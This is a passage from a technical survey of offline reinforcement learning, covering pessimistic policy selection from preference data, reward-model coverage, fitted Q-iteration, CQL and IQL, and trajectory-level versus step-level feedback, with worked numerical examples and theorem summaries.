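Pessimism scores each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues' version starts with the usual maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ and forms a confidence set of all weights whose distance from θ̂ is within the error bound of Lemma 3.1. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward, relative to the reference, that any weights in this set give. The learner returns the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

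With linear rewards, the worst case has a simple formula:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖

The first term is the fitted reward relative to the reference. The second is a penalty equal to the error bound *f* times the coverage norm, so a policy that the data represent poorly needs a much higher fitted reward to be selected.

In the A/B/C example, suppose C has won its comparison, the reference is A, and the confidence set contains every set of rewards whose log-likelihood is within 3 of the maximum.

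| Answer | Fitted reward relative to A | Plausible range | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | about −1 | −1.006 to −0.994 | −1.006 |
| C | at the cap | −2.95 to the cap | −2.95 |

The pessimistic policy picks A. C's pessimistic score would rise above A's only if C won at least five comparisons out of five.

This caution loses reward if C is really better than A by 1. After a single comparison, the greedy policy would then pick C 73% of the time, while the pessimistic policy would never pick it. In this example, the greedy policy earns a higher average reward whenever C has more than a 27% chance of being better than A. Pessimism is therefore the better rule when rarely tested actions are mostly bad. That is plausible if the data came from a competent policy, which would have good reason to avoid the actions it rarely takes, but less plausible if the data came from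 a poor one.

### The guarantee for pessimism and its lower bound

Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π* − v)‖

The square root is the estimation bound again, and the norm measures how well the data represent the optimal policy π*. The bound does not depend on how well the data cover any other policy. It also holds with any comparator policy in place of π*, which is useful if the data barely represent the optimal policy but represent a fairly good one well.

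The proof splits the suboptimality into three parts:

1. how far the pessimistic score of π* falls below its true value;
2. how far the pessimistic score of π* exceeds that of the learned policy;
3. how far the pessimistic score of the learned policy exceeds its true value.

Part 2 cannot be positive, because the learned policy has the highest pessimistic score. Part 3 cannot be positive either if the true weights lie in the confidence set, because the worst case over the set is then no better than the true value. Only part 1 can then be positive, and it depends only on the uncertainty about π*. For a greedy policy, part 3 can be large, and in the A/B/C example it accounts for the whole failure.

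Theorem 3.10 gives a matching lower bound. For some choice of features, no learning method can guarantee a suboptimality below a constant times Λ√(d/n) on all problems in which the coverage norm of the optimal policy, with *v* = 0, is at most Λ. In the construction, one action is either slightly better or slightly worse than another, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve it. Any learner needs enough of those comparisons to tell whether the action is better or worse. The bounds in the two theorems depend in the same way on the number of features, the amount of data and the coverage. The construction uses only small rewards, so it does not settle whether the exponential factor 1/γ in Theorem 3.2 is necessary.

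### Why the score needs a reference

Learning from comparisons needs the reference vector *v*, unlike standard offline learning from scalar rewards, because comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of reward. Without *v*, the worst-case reward for any single action can be very low even when the learner knows exactly how the action ranks.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them measure the weight on the second feature but not the weight on the first. Without a reference, the coverage norm of the first action includes the first feature, whose weight is unknown, so the norm grows without limit as λ approaches 0. If the reference *v* is the feature vector of the second action, subtracting it from the first action's features leaves (0, 1), which has a norm of at most 1. For any given weights, subtracting *v* changes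 every action's reward by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

### FREEHAND

The linear analysis does not cover most reward models in use. Zhan and colleagues give an algorithm, FREEHAND, for general reward models that score whole trajectories. It fits the most likely reward model in some class, such as a set of neural networks, then keeps every model in the class whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the maximum. This is the kind of confidence set in the table above, where ζ was 3. FREEHAND returns the policy

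π̂ = argmax over π of min over r of [ J(π; r) − E_ref[r] ]

where the minimum runs over the reward models it kept, and E_ref[r] is the average reward of trajectories from a reference distribution.

Its guarantee needs a measure of coverage suited to comparisons. For a candidate reward model *r*, let *e* be the error r* − r, where r* is the true reward. The coefficient is

C_r = max over r of E[ e(τ_target) − e(τ_ref) ] / √( E[ (e(τ₀) − e(τ₁))² ] )

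or 0 if this is negative. The numerator is the error in the average reward gap between the comparator policy and the reference. The denominator is the typical error in the gaps between the pairs of trajectories that judges compared. The coefficient is therefore large if some reward model in the class is nearly right about the pairs in the data and badly wrong about the comparator policy. A more restricted class contains fewer such models, so the coefficient can be much smaller than a ratio of visiting frequencies would suggest.

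Theorem 1 assumes that the class contains the true reward (realizability), that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, and that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_target) − J(π̂) ≤ √( c · C_r² · κ² · log(𝒩/δ) / N )

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, *c* is a constant, κ reflects how flat the link function becomes at large reward gaps, and 𝒩 measures the size of the class of reward models. For a linear model, log 𝒩 is roughly the number of features. If the learner must also estimate the environment's behaviour from the data, the bound has another term, with its own coefficient for how well the data represent the comparator's states and actions.

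FREEHAND also guarantees a minimum level of performance. If the comparator policy is the reference itself, the numerator of C_r is 0, and so is the bound. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using one of the two distributions that generated the compared trajectories as the reference. The learned policy then does at least as well as that part of the data, with high probability. Because the reference scores 0 under every reward model, the policy with the best worst-case score scores at least 0 in its worst case, and its true score is at least as high. In practice the learner estimates the reference's average reward from a sample, which adds an error that shrinks as 1/√N.

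The guaranteed average reward can be low. If the reference policy picks A and B half the time each, the guaranteed average is 0.5 below A's. The coefficient can also be very large for long trajectories, though *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on coverage of individual states and actions.

### Good actions that the data leave out

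No offline method can tell whether an action is good if the data contain no information about it. Suppose a fourth answer, D, shares no features with the others and appears in no comparison. The dataset would look the same whether D were better than A by 1 or worse by 1, so any rule that picks D in one case also picks it in the other. A pessimistic policy avoids D in both cases. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

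If the comparisons form disconnected groups, with A, B and C in one and D and E in the other, the choice of reference can decide the result. With A as the reference, the pessimistic policy stays among A, B and C, because D and E could be far worse. With D as the reference, it picks D or E for the same reason. If the reference is the data's own mixture, with 60% of answers from A, B and C and 40% from D and E, and the cap on rewards is high, the pessimistic policy keeps the 60–40 split and picks the best answer within each group. With any other split, its reward relative to the reference would depend on the unknown gap between the groups.

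Pessimism also relies on the confidence set containing the true reward. If no reward model in the class is correct, the worst-case reward over the class may be higher than the true reward, and the proof no longer works. For non-linear reward functions, Zhu and colleagues give an error bound that does not shrink to zero as the data grow. A confidence set built from that bound would stay wide however many comparisons the learner had.

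### The cost of computing a worst case

Finding the policy with the best worst case is difficult in general because the learner has to search over policies and, for each policy, over reward models. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an approximation that replaces the hard limit on log-likelihood with a penalty for reward models that fit the comparisons badly. Training then alternates between gradient steps that improve the policy under the current reward model and steps that change the reward model to lower the policy's score relative to the reference. The penalty keeps the reward model consistent with the judges' choices. They prove their guarantee only for the exact search.

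*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) also frames the problem as a game between a policy and a model, but its algorithm needs no explicit confidence set. The algorithm is computationally efficient, and the number of comparisons it needs is bounded, provided the data represent the relevant trajectories well enough. On continuous control tasks, it performed about as well as the best existing methods.

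A form of pessimism that takes less computation subtracts a penalty from each action's fitted reward, with a larger penalty for actions that appear in fewer comparisons. This doesn't work if the fitted reward has no cap. In the A/B/C example, C's fitted reward is infinite after a win, and subtracting a finite penalty leaves it infinite. In their 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 actions and found that both the penalised version and ordinary maximum likelihood failed. They suspect that the lack of a cap caused the penalised version to fail, but they ran only one random seed. They add that a neural network's rewards may have no cap either, and that calculating exact confidence intervals for a network is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

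Their alternative, iterative data smoothing, moves every label part of the way from the judge's choice towards the model's current prediction after each pass through the data. For a pair with many comparisons, the rewards adjust before the labels have moved much, so the rewards come close to their true values. For a pair with very few, the label moves towards the prediction before the rewards have changed much. In the A/B/C example, C's reward would stay near its starting value while A's rose above it.

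The same paper offers an explanation for why developers often train a reward model for just one pass. If all the rewards start equal, one gradient step on the whole dataset ranks actions by wins minus losses. After a million comparisons with B, A has a total of about 462,000, while C has 1 from its lucky win, so the policy picks A. But this rule favors actions that are compared often. An excellent action that won all ten of its comparisons would rank far below a mediocre one that won slightly more than half of its thousands of comparisons.

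### Low prediction error and poor policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data, but a policy trained against the reward model moves towards the answers with the highest scores. If those answers are rare in that data, the reward model can have a very low error and still produce a bad policy.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a case in which a language model gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time. Good answers have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1. The reward model correctly scores good answers 0 but scores bad ones +1. Its mean squared error on the language model's answers is only 0.004. Training with a penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where a higher β means a weaker penalty. The share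 of bad answers rises from 0.1% to 13% with β = 5, and to 96% with β = 10.

The authors also prove when low error is enough. They compare the policy trained on the reward model with the one that training on the true reward would give, and measure the difference, or regret, in true reward minus the training penalty:

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × Var(r* − r)

The variance is the reward model's error on the labelled answers, ignoring any constant offset. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under a trained policy and its probability in the labelled data. The trained policies here are the two above and those that training on a blend of the two rewards would give. A small error therefore guarantees a small regret if the labelled data cover the answers of all these policies well. In the example with β = 10, poor coverage causes the regret, and the coverage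 factor is about 957. The bound is loose, at about 19 compared with an actual regret of 1.6.

Labelling more typical answers fixes this slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bad answers, and each label corrects the reward model only for the answer it describes. With β = 10, even 1.8 million labels on the original model's answers would probably leave the trained policy giving a bad answer at least 20% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing the answers to label from a distribution that covers every policy the training might plausibly produce. This would need about 20,000 labels in the example. The labels here are scalar scores, which is further evidence that the failure does not depend on using comparisons. Their method assumes that the true reward is within a known distance of the reward model's, which they acknowledge a developer usually cannot check. In experiments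 on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the method reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors, while labelling the original model's answers did not.

A reward model's test accuracy is still informative about the quality of the resulting policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on a preference dataset, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several candidate answers, and 0.61 when it was trained with PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to policies of quite different quality.

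Randomly flipped labels spread errors across all kinds of answer, whereas missing comparisons concentrate them in particular kinds, so accuracy may be a worse guide where coverage is poor than these correlations suggest. How informative accuracy is also depends on which answers the test includes. For PPO, it was most informative on pairs of highly ranked and middling answers, and for picking the best of several candidates, on pairs of middling and poor answers. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy further towards answers with high true rewards. Drawing the test answers from the model they later optimised raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for picking the best candidate.

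## What temporal-difference learning needs from scalar-reward data

With a horizon of 1, gaps in the data cause the same failure for scalar rewards as for comparisons. Over longer horizons, temporal-difference learning also spreads errors between states, because overrating an action in one state raises the estimated value of the states that lead to that state, including those with plenty of data.

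### Fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration is the standard model of TD learning on a fixed dataset. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the prototype of deep Q-networks, a popular method that represents the Q-function with a neural network. It works as follows:

1. Start with any Q-function, such as a network with random weights.
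2. For every record of a state *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next state *s′*, compute the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in *s′*.
3. Fit a new Q-function to these targets by least squares.
4. Return to step 2 with the new Q-function, and after many rounds act greedily.

Each round is an ordinary regression, but the targets change between rounds because they are computed from the previous fit. The maximum in step 2 also includes actions that never appear in the data.

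Suppose a task has three states and no discounting. In the first state, the program can stop for a reward of 2 or continue to the second state for a reward of 0. The second state leads to the third, also with a reward of 0. In the third state, the program can finish for a reward of 1 or jump for a reward of 0. The log contains every action except jump, whose initial Q-value happens to be 5.

| Action | In the data | True value | Initial guess | After round 1 | After round 2 |
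|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stop | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| State 1, go | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| State 2, go | yes | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| State 3, finish | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State 3, jump | no | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The error moves back one state per round. The greedy policy ends up going on twice and then jumping, which earns 0, although the log contains the exact reward for stopping. By the end of round 2 the Q-function matches every target perfectly, so the training loss gives no warning. More records of the same actions would not help either. (A neural network's guess for jump would drift as it fitted the other actions, but nothing would steer it towards 0.)

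Taking the maximum over estimated action values biases the errors upwards. If ten untested actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is 1.54 on average. An online learner would try that action, observe a lower reward than estimated and correct the estimate. An offline learner never receives that correction, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

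### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration finds a good policy if the data cover every policy well and the class of Q-functions satisfies Bellman completeness. With probability at least 1 − δ, after enough rounds, the suboptimality is at most a fraction ε of the largest possible return, provided the number of records is at least

n = c · C · log(|F|/δ) / ( ε² (1 − γ)⁴ )

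Here *c* is a constant, |F| is the number of functions in the class, and *C* is the all-policy concentrability coefficient. In the three-state task *C* is infinite, because some policies jump and the data contain no jumps. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required number of records by 10,000.

Good coverage depends on the environment as well as on how the data were collected. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which each of *H* steps offers |A| actions and only the last step gives a reward. One of the |A|^H endpoints has a slightly higher reward than the rest. With four actions and ten steps, there are about a million endpoints, and no data distribution covers them all well. Coverage is easier when many states represent the same situation. If a program sees camera images generated from a small number of hidden positions, there is always a data distribution whose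 *C* equals the number of positions times the number of actions.

Realizability, which Zhan and colleagues assume for rewards, here requires the function class to contain the optimal Q-function. Completeness is stronger because it requires that, for every function in the class, the class also contains the function produced by one exact value backup. Without completeness, the target in step 3 may be a function outside the class.

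A small version of an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows what goes wrong. There are two states and only one action, so the data cover every action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. The class contains value functions that give state 1 the value *w* and state 2 the value 2*w*. The correct function has w = 0, so realizability holds. Suppose γ is 0.95, the two states appear equally often in the data, and *w* starts at 1. The target for both states is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. No *w* gives both states this value, and the least-squares fit is w = 1.14. Each further round multiplies *w* by 1.14, so after 50 rounds it is about 700.

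A smaller class containing only the function with w = 0 would have avoided this. It is complete because backing up zeros gives zeros. Adding functions can break completeness, though it can never break realizability. A developer therefore cannot assume that using a larger network makes the theory apply.

Minimising the squared TD error directly, instead of in rounds, would find w = 0 here, but it fails when transitions are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to X, which earns 1, or to Y, which earns 0. The correct values are 0.5 for the action, 1 for X and 0 for Y. With these values, the action still has a squared TD error of 0.25, because neither outcome equals the average. If half the records start with the action and a quarter each start from X and Y, moving X to 0.75 and Y to 0.25 halves the average squared error, so minimising it gives the wrong values even with unlimited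 data. Chen and Jiang analyse a correction that estimates the part of the error due to randomness and subtracts it. The estimate needs a second class of functions that contains every backup of the first, so completeness is again required.

### Coverage and realizability are not enough

These examples show only that particular algorithms fail. Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm can succeed with coverage and realizability alone, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

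In their construction, the program makes only one choice that matters. Ignoring discounting, action 1 is worth 3/8. Action 2 leads to one of a very large number of intermediate states, and from there to a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of the reward of 1 is 1/4 in the first version of the task, which makes action 1 better, and 1/2 in the second, which makes action 2 better.

The log contains many transitions out of intermediate states, but counting how often they lead to the rewarded outcome doesn't distinguish the two versions. Some intermediate states are decoys, which no policy can reach and which never lead to the rewarded outcome. Decoys make up half of the intermediate states in version one and three quarters in version two. The other intermediate states lead to the rewarded outcome with probability ¼ in version one and ½ in version two, so the share of logged transitions that reach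 it is ½ × ¼ = 1/8 in version one and ¼ × ½ = 1/8 in version two. The shares of the other outcomes also match. One outcome, reachable only from decoys, has a different reward in each version, but the log doesn't include that reward. The coverage condition doesn't require it to, because no policy can reach that outcome.

The concentrability coefficient is only 16, and the class contains two Q-functions, one of which is correct. Neither function helps to identify the decoys, because each gives the same value to all intermediate states. A learner has to detect individual states that recur in the log, and the number of records it needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. A thousand records are provably too few once there are about 8 trillion states, which is small compared with the number of possible images.

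Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. Removing the decoys from the log would make the task trivial. Completeness would also rule out the construction. Backing up one version's Q-function in the other version gives decoys and real states different values, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of decoys.

Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data logged by running a mixture of policies, which, unlike the data in the first construction, cannot contain unreachable states. The required number of records must still grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, then showed that logging whole trajectories from one policy does not remove the obstacle. They study policy evaluation, the task of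 estimating a given policy's return. In their examples, the concentrability coefficient grows only polynomially with the horizon, but the number of trajectories required grows exponentially.

These are worst cases, and extra structure can avoid them. Foster and colleagues point out that coverage and realizability are sufficient if transitions are deterministic. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) gives a positive result for policy evaluation when values are linear in known features and the log contains whole trajectories.

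### When the data cover only a good policy

The guarantee for fitted Q-iteration requires data that cover every policy. For reward models with a horizon of 1, pessimism reduced this requirement to covering the comparator policy. Over several steps, covering a single policy is not enough even when completeness is also assumed, as Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*.

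In their example, the rewards for two possible first actions differ by a small amount Δ. The action with the larger reward leads to room B and the other to room A, through so many intermediate states that the learner cannot trace which action leads to which room. The log contains only one action in each room, with a reward of 1 in room B and 0 in room A. Room A also has two untested actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −2, but the learner cannot tell from the log which is which.

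Both rooms are worth 1 to an agent with full knowledge, so the optimal Q-function gives the two first actions nearly the same value. But a learner restricted to safe actions gets nothing from room A. A learner that fails to detect a difference of Δ normally loses only Δ, but here one that guesses loses about ½ on average, however small Δ is. When Δ is 0.01, avoiding that loss can take on the order of 10,000 records.

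The possible loss also depends on how a learner applies pessimism. Suppose two Q-functions are plausible. One gives actions *x* and *y* values of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Some earlier methods choose the function with the lower maximum and act greedily on it. They would take *y*, which risks a loss of 1. A learner that chooses the action with the highest worst-case value would take *x*, which risks a loss of only 0.02.

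### Fitted rewards over many steps

Fitting a reward model involves none of this, because its targets stay fixed and realizability is enough. Held-out labels also give a reliable estimate of the model's error on similar data. When the horizon is 1, TD learning has the same advantages, because its target is just the reward.

Testing a policy over many steps on logged data is much harder than testing a reward model. The simplest unbiased method, importance sampling, weights each logged trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* shows that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the old policy picked between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always takes a particular one, only about one logged trajectory in a million gets a nonzero weight.

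A learner that starts from comparisons faces the same difficulty once it optimises the fitted rewards. In the three-state task, a reward model could have zero error on the recorded actions (stopping, going on and finishing) and still predict a reward of 5 for jumping. Planning with that model would assign a value of 5 to going on, as fitted Q-iteration did.

Learning from whole-trajectory labels can require stronger assumptions than learning from logged per-step rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* analyses an algorithm that learns per-step rewards from scores or preferences over whole trajectories while also learning a value function. Because the reward estimate changes during training, the proof requires completeness for every candidate reward function, not only the true one. With a logged reward at each step, the learner backs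 up only one reward function.

Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for comparisons does not require completeness, but only because the learner knows how the environment responds to actions or has a class of models that includes the true dynamics. Chen and Jiang prove that a learner with scalar rewards and such a class of models needs no separate completeness assumption either. The model of the environment, rather than the use of comparisons, therefore removes the requirement.

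### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the TD loss and adds a penalty on high values for actions outside the data. In a common version, the penalty is

α × average over recorded (s, a) of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in state *s*. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so training pushes down whichever actions currently look best. The second term pushes up the recorded ones. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practitioners often set α between 1 and 10, or let it adjust itself to the gap between the values of untested and recorded actions.

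When a state has one recorded action and one untested action, the bracketed term equals log(1 + exp(Q(untested) − Q(recorded))), which is the logistic loss for a comparison that the recorded action won. In effect, CQL adds an artificial preference for recorded actions to the evidence from rewards.

In the three-state task, the artificial comparison is between finishing and jumping. The value of jumping starts 4 points higher, so the penalty lowers it with almost maximum strength, and no recorded reward raises it again. Once it has fallen well below the value of finishing, the value of going on is no longer overestimated. If the log contains both first-state actions equally often, the greedy policy returns to stopping.

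A large α distorts the values, because the penalty pulls them towards reproducing how often each action appears in the log. If going on appeared nine times as often as stopping, a large enough α would make going on look better again, even though the log records both rewards. CQL would also avoid jumping even if jumping were really worth 5.

Until recently, CQL had theoretical guarantees only for problems small enough to list every state in a table. Liu and colleagues prove the first guarantee for general classes of Q-functions. Their proof assumes completeness, coverage of the optimal policy, and an objective that penalises moving away from a reference policy.

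### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues, never uses the Q-value of an action missing from the data. It fits a separate value *V(s)* to the Q-values of the actions recorded in each state, and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for the Q-function. IQL fits *V(s)* as an expectile, an average that weights errors unequally, because an ordinary average would give the value of the policy that produced the log. With a setting of 0.9, the expectile gives Q-values above the estimate nine times as much weight as those below it.

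Suppose a state has two recorded actions, worth 0 and 10, each making up half the records. The average is 5, and the 0.9 expectile is 9. The 0.99 expectile is 9.9, so raising the level moves the estimate toward the value of the best recorded action without taking a maximum over untested ones. The estimate is much lower when good actions are rare. If the action worth 10 makes up only 1% of the records, the 0.9 expectile is about 0.8.

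IQL then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds *V(s)*. In the three-state task, finishing is the only recorded action in state 3, so that state has a value of 1, and the guess for jumping is never used in a target.

### Whether offline learners need explicit conservatism

CQL and IQL both rest on the assumption that an untested action is not worth the risk. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, using the example of a two-armed slot machine. In the log, arm 0 pays out half the time and arm 1 never appears. A sufficiently conservative learner always plays arm 0. Their alternative, a Bayesian learner, considers the whole range of plausible payouts and tries arm 1 before committing to either arm. Over 100 plays, trying arm 1 ten times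 would lose about 4 payouts if that arm pays 10% of the time. If it pays 90% of the time, finding this out and staying with arm 1 would gain about 40.

For larger tasks, Ni and colleagues train 100 models of the environment on the log and use how much their predictions differ as a measure of uncertainty. They then train a policy with memory in these models, so that it learns to adapt to whichever one it is in. They don't penalise untested actions, so they control overestimation with long simulated trajectories, which they cut off when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. Longer trajectories reduce the weight on the bootstrapped value, which is γᵏ for a target built from *k* simulated steps. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256.

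The method, NEUBAY, was tested on 33 robot-control datasets. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. This fits the earlier point that pessimism suits data from a competent policy, although narrow data also make the models less reliable.

Ablations on the 12 main locomotion datasets tested the two ways of controlling overestimation separately. A small penalty for uncertainty left the average score almost unchanged at about 80, and a very large one reduced it to 57. Cutting simulated trajectories short once disagreement exceeded the level that 90% of the logged data stays below reduced the score to 23, as value estimates rose sharply. The best choice varied by task, however. On one hopping-robot dataset, adding a penalty raised the score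 from 54 to 106. These experiments show that a learner can often do without explicit penalties, but it still needs some control on bootstrapping. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common practice on these benchmarks but impossible for a truly offline learner.

Unlike CQL and IQL, the method also needs rewards during deployment, because its policy takes past rewards as input. A system trained on comparisons would have to get those rewards from its reward model, whose scores are least reliable for the untested actions the policy tries.

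Other work suggests that the amount of pessimism matters less than how consistently it is applied. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained networks to copy deliberately lowered Q-values for a simulated robot arm. They trained on four mounting positions, a quarter turn apart, and tested on any angle. When they lowered the values in the same way at all four positions, test performance stayed close to optimal, even with reductions of ten times the maximum return. When the reductions differed between positions, test performance fell as the reductions grew, although the policy was still optimal at the four training positions.

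Offline data tend to produce the uneven kind, since a method such as CQL lowers an action's value only where the log lacks that action. Weltevrede and colleagues tried several ways of using rotated copies of the data with both CQL and IQL. Adding the copies to the training set, the usual approach, helped less than training the final policy to act consistently across rotations.

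## Comparing whole trajectories and comparing single actions

A learner that receives one label for a whole trajectory has to divide the credit among the steps. This can be impossible even if the judge is perfectly consistent, because some sets of trajectories provide no way to distinguish one step's contribution from another's.

### Two steps and two actions

Suppose a task has two steps, and at each step the program goes left or right. Its choices don't affect the state, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at the two steps. Let x₁ be the reward for left minus the reward for right at the first step, and x₂ the same difference at the second.

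The log contains only two trajectories, (left, right) and (right, left), in equal numbers, so each action appears half the time at each step. But the only informative comparison is between these two trajectories, whose rewards differ by x₁ − x₂. Knowing x₁ − x₂ does not help to find x₁ + x₂, the difference in reward between (left, left) and (right, right).

Suppose one action earns 1 and the other earns 0 at both steps. Whichever action earns 1, both logged trajectories earn 1 and judges split evenly between them. The best trajectory earns 2, but it is (left, left) if left earns 1 and (right, right) if right does. No learner can distinguish these two cases, so every learner has an average suboptimality of at least 1 in one of them. Scores for whole trajectories would not help, because both logged trajectories score 1 in either case. Per-step rewards would distinguish the cases after one trajectory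 of each kind.

If the program had chosen each action by a separate coin toss, each action would still appear half the time at each step, but all four trajectories would occur. Comparing (left, left) with (right, left) would reveal x₁, and comparing it with (left, right) would reveal x₂. One pair in eight would even compare (left, left) directly with (right, right).

### Two sets of theorems that seem to disagree

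C_step is the usual concentrability coefficient of a policy π, which uses the frequencies of individual states and actions at each step. A stricter coefficient, C_traj, uses the frequencies of whole trajectories:

C_traj = max over trajectories τ of d^π(τ) / μ(τ)

For the policy that always goes left, C_step is 2 in both logs. C_traj is 4 in the coin-toss log and infinite in the two-trajectory log. Even with coin tosses, C_traj grows quickly with the horizon. Over 20 steps it is 2²⁰, or about a million, while C_step is still 2.

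Zhan and colleagues prove that C_traj can be as large as C_step to the power *H*, and that good per-step coverage is not enough to learn from trajectory comparisons. Their Theorem 2 uses the two-trajectory log with extra steps that have zero reward. For any C_step above 1 and any horizon of at least 2, they give problems in which every method is suboptimal by at least a constant times min(C_step − 1, 1). This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so more data cannot lower it. Their Theorem 3 shows that even with a finite C_traj, the worst-case suboptimality shrinks no faster than √((C_traj − 1)/N) for large *N*. They conclude that trajectory feedback is intrinsically harder to learn from than step-by-step feedback.

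Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They fit a reward model to trajectories' total scores by least squares, and prove that its error in predicting any policy's return is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √( C_step · log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here *n* is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and total scores lie between 0 and 1. A learner can fill in the missing per-step rewards with the model's predictions and run any offline algorithm that expects per-step rewards. This method needs good coverage of every policy the algorithm might return, though a pessimistic version needs good coverage only of the comparator policy. Another theorem extends the result to comparisons. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, by Ren and Xie (2026), also gives guarantees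 that depend on C_step, for both scores and comparisons.

These results are compatible because their proofs make different assumptions about where the trajectories come from. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories. In their hard example, the program goes right at the second step exactly when it went left at the first, although the state is the same both times. A Markov policy, which chooses its action from the current state alone, cannot do this. Both Jia and colleagues and Ren and Xie assume that a single Markov policy produced the whole log, and their proofs depend on this assumption. The form of the reward does not explain the apparent conflict, since all the results except Theorem 3 concern rewards that are sums over steps.

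Theorem 3 does not conflict with them either. When the horizon is 1, C_step and C_traj are equal. For longer horizons, the theorem's construction gives a bonus or a penalty only to trajectories that repeat one particular action throughout, and such a reward is not a sum of per-step rewards.

### The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma

A reward model fitted to whole trajectories can predict the total reward of every logged trajectory correctly while misjudging the reward at every step. In the two-trajectory log, a model could overrate left by 5 and underrate right by 5 at both steps. These errors cancel in both logged trajectories, but the model overrates (left, left) by 10. The central lemma in Jia and colleagues' proof shows that data from a single Markov policy limit this kind of cancellation.

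Let *G(τ)* be the model's total error on a trajectory, the sum of its errors at each step. The lemma states that, up to constants and logarithms,

E_π[G²] ≤ H³ · C_step · E_μ[G²]

where μ is the policy that produced the log. If the total error is small on logged trajectories, it is also fairly small on another policy's trajectories, and the price depends on C_step rather than C_traj.

Under a Markov policy, once the current state is known, the steps before it don't help predict the steps after it, so the errors before and after that state vary independently. Their sum can be consistently small only if the error before the state is nearly always close to some fixed value and the error after it is close to minus that value. States where this fails must be rare in the log, and the new policy visits them at most C_step times as often. A trajectory that avoids all such states has a small total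 error.

For comparisons, which do not reveal a constant error in *G*, Ren and Xie use a sharper version that follows from work by Yuan and colleagues:

(E_π[G] − E_μ[G])² ≤ H · C_step · Var_μ(G)

It has a short proof:

1. Treat the model's error at each step as a reward. Let *A(s, a)* be the advantage of an action, which is the expected total from taking *a* and then following μ, minus the expected total from following μ straight away.
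2. The difference E_π[G] − E_μ[G] equals the sum, over the *H* steps, of the average advantage of the actions that π takes. This is a standard identity.
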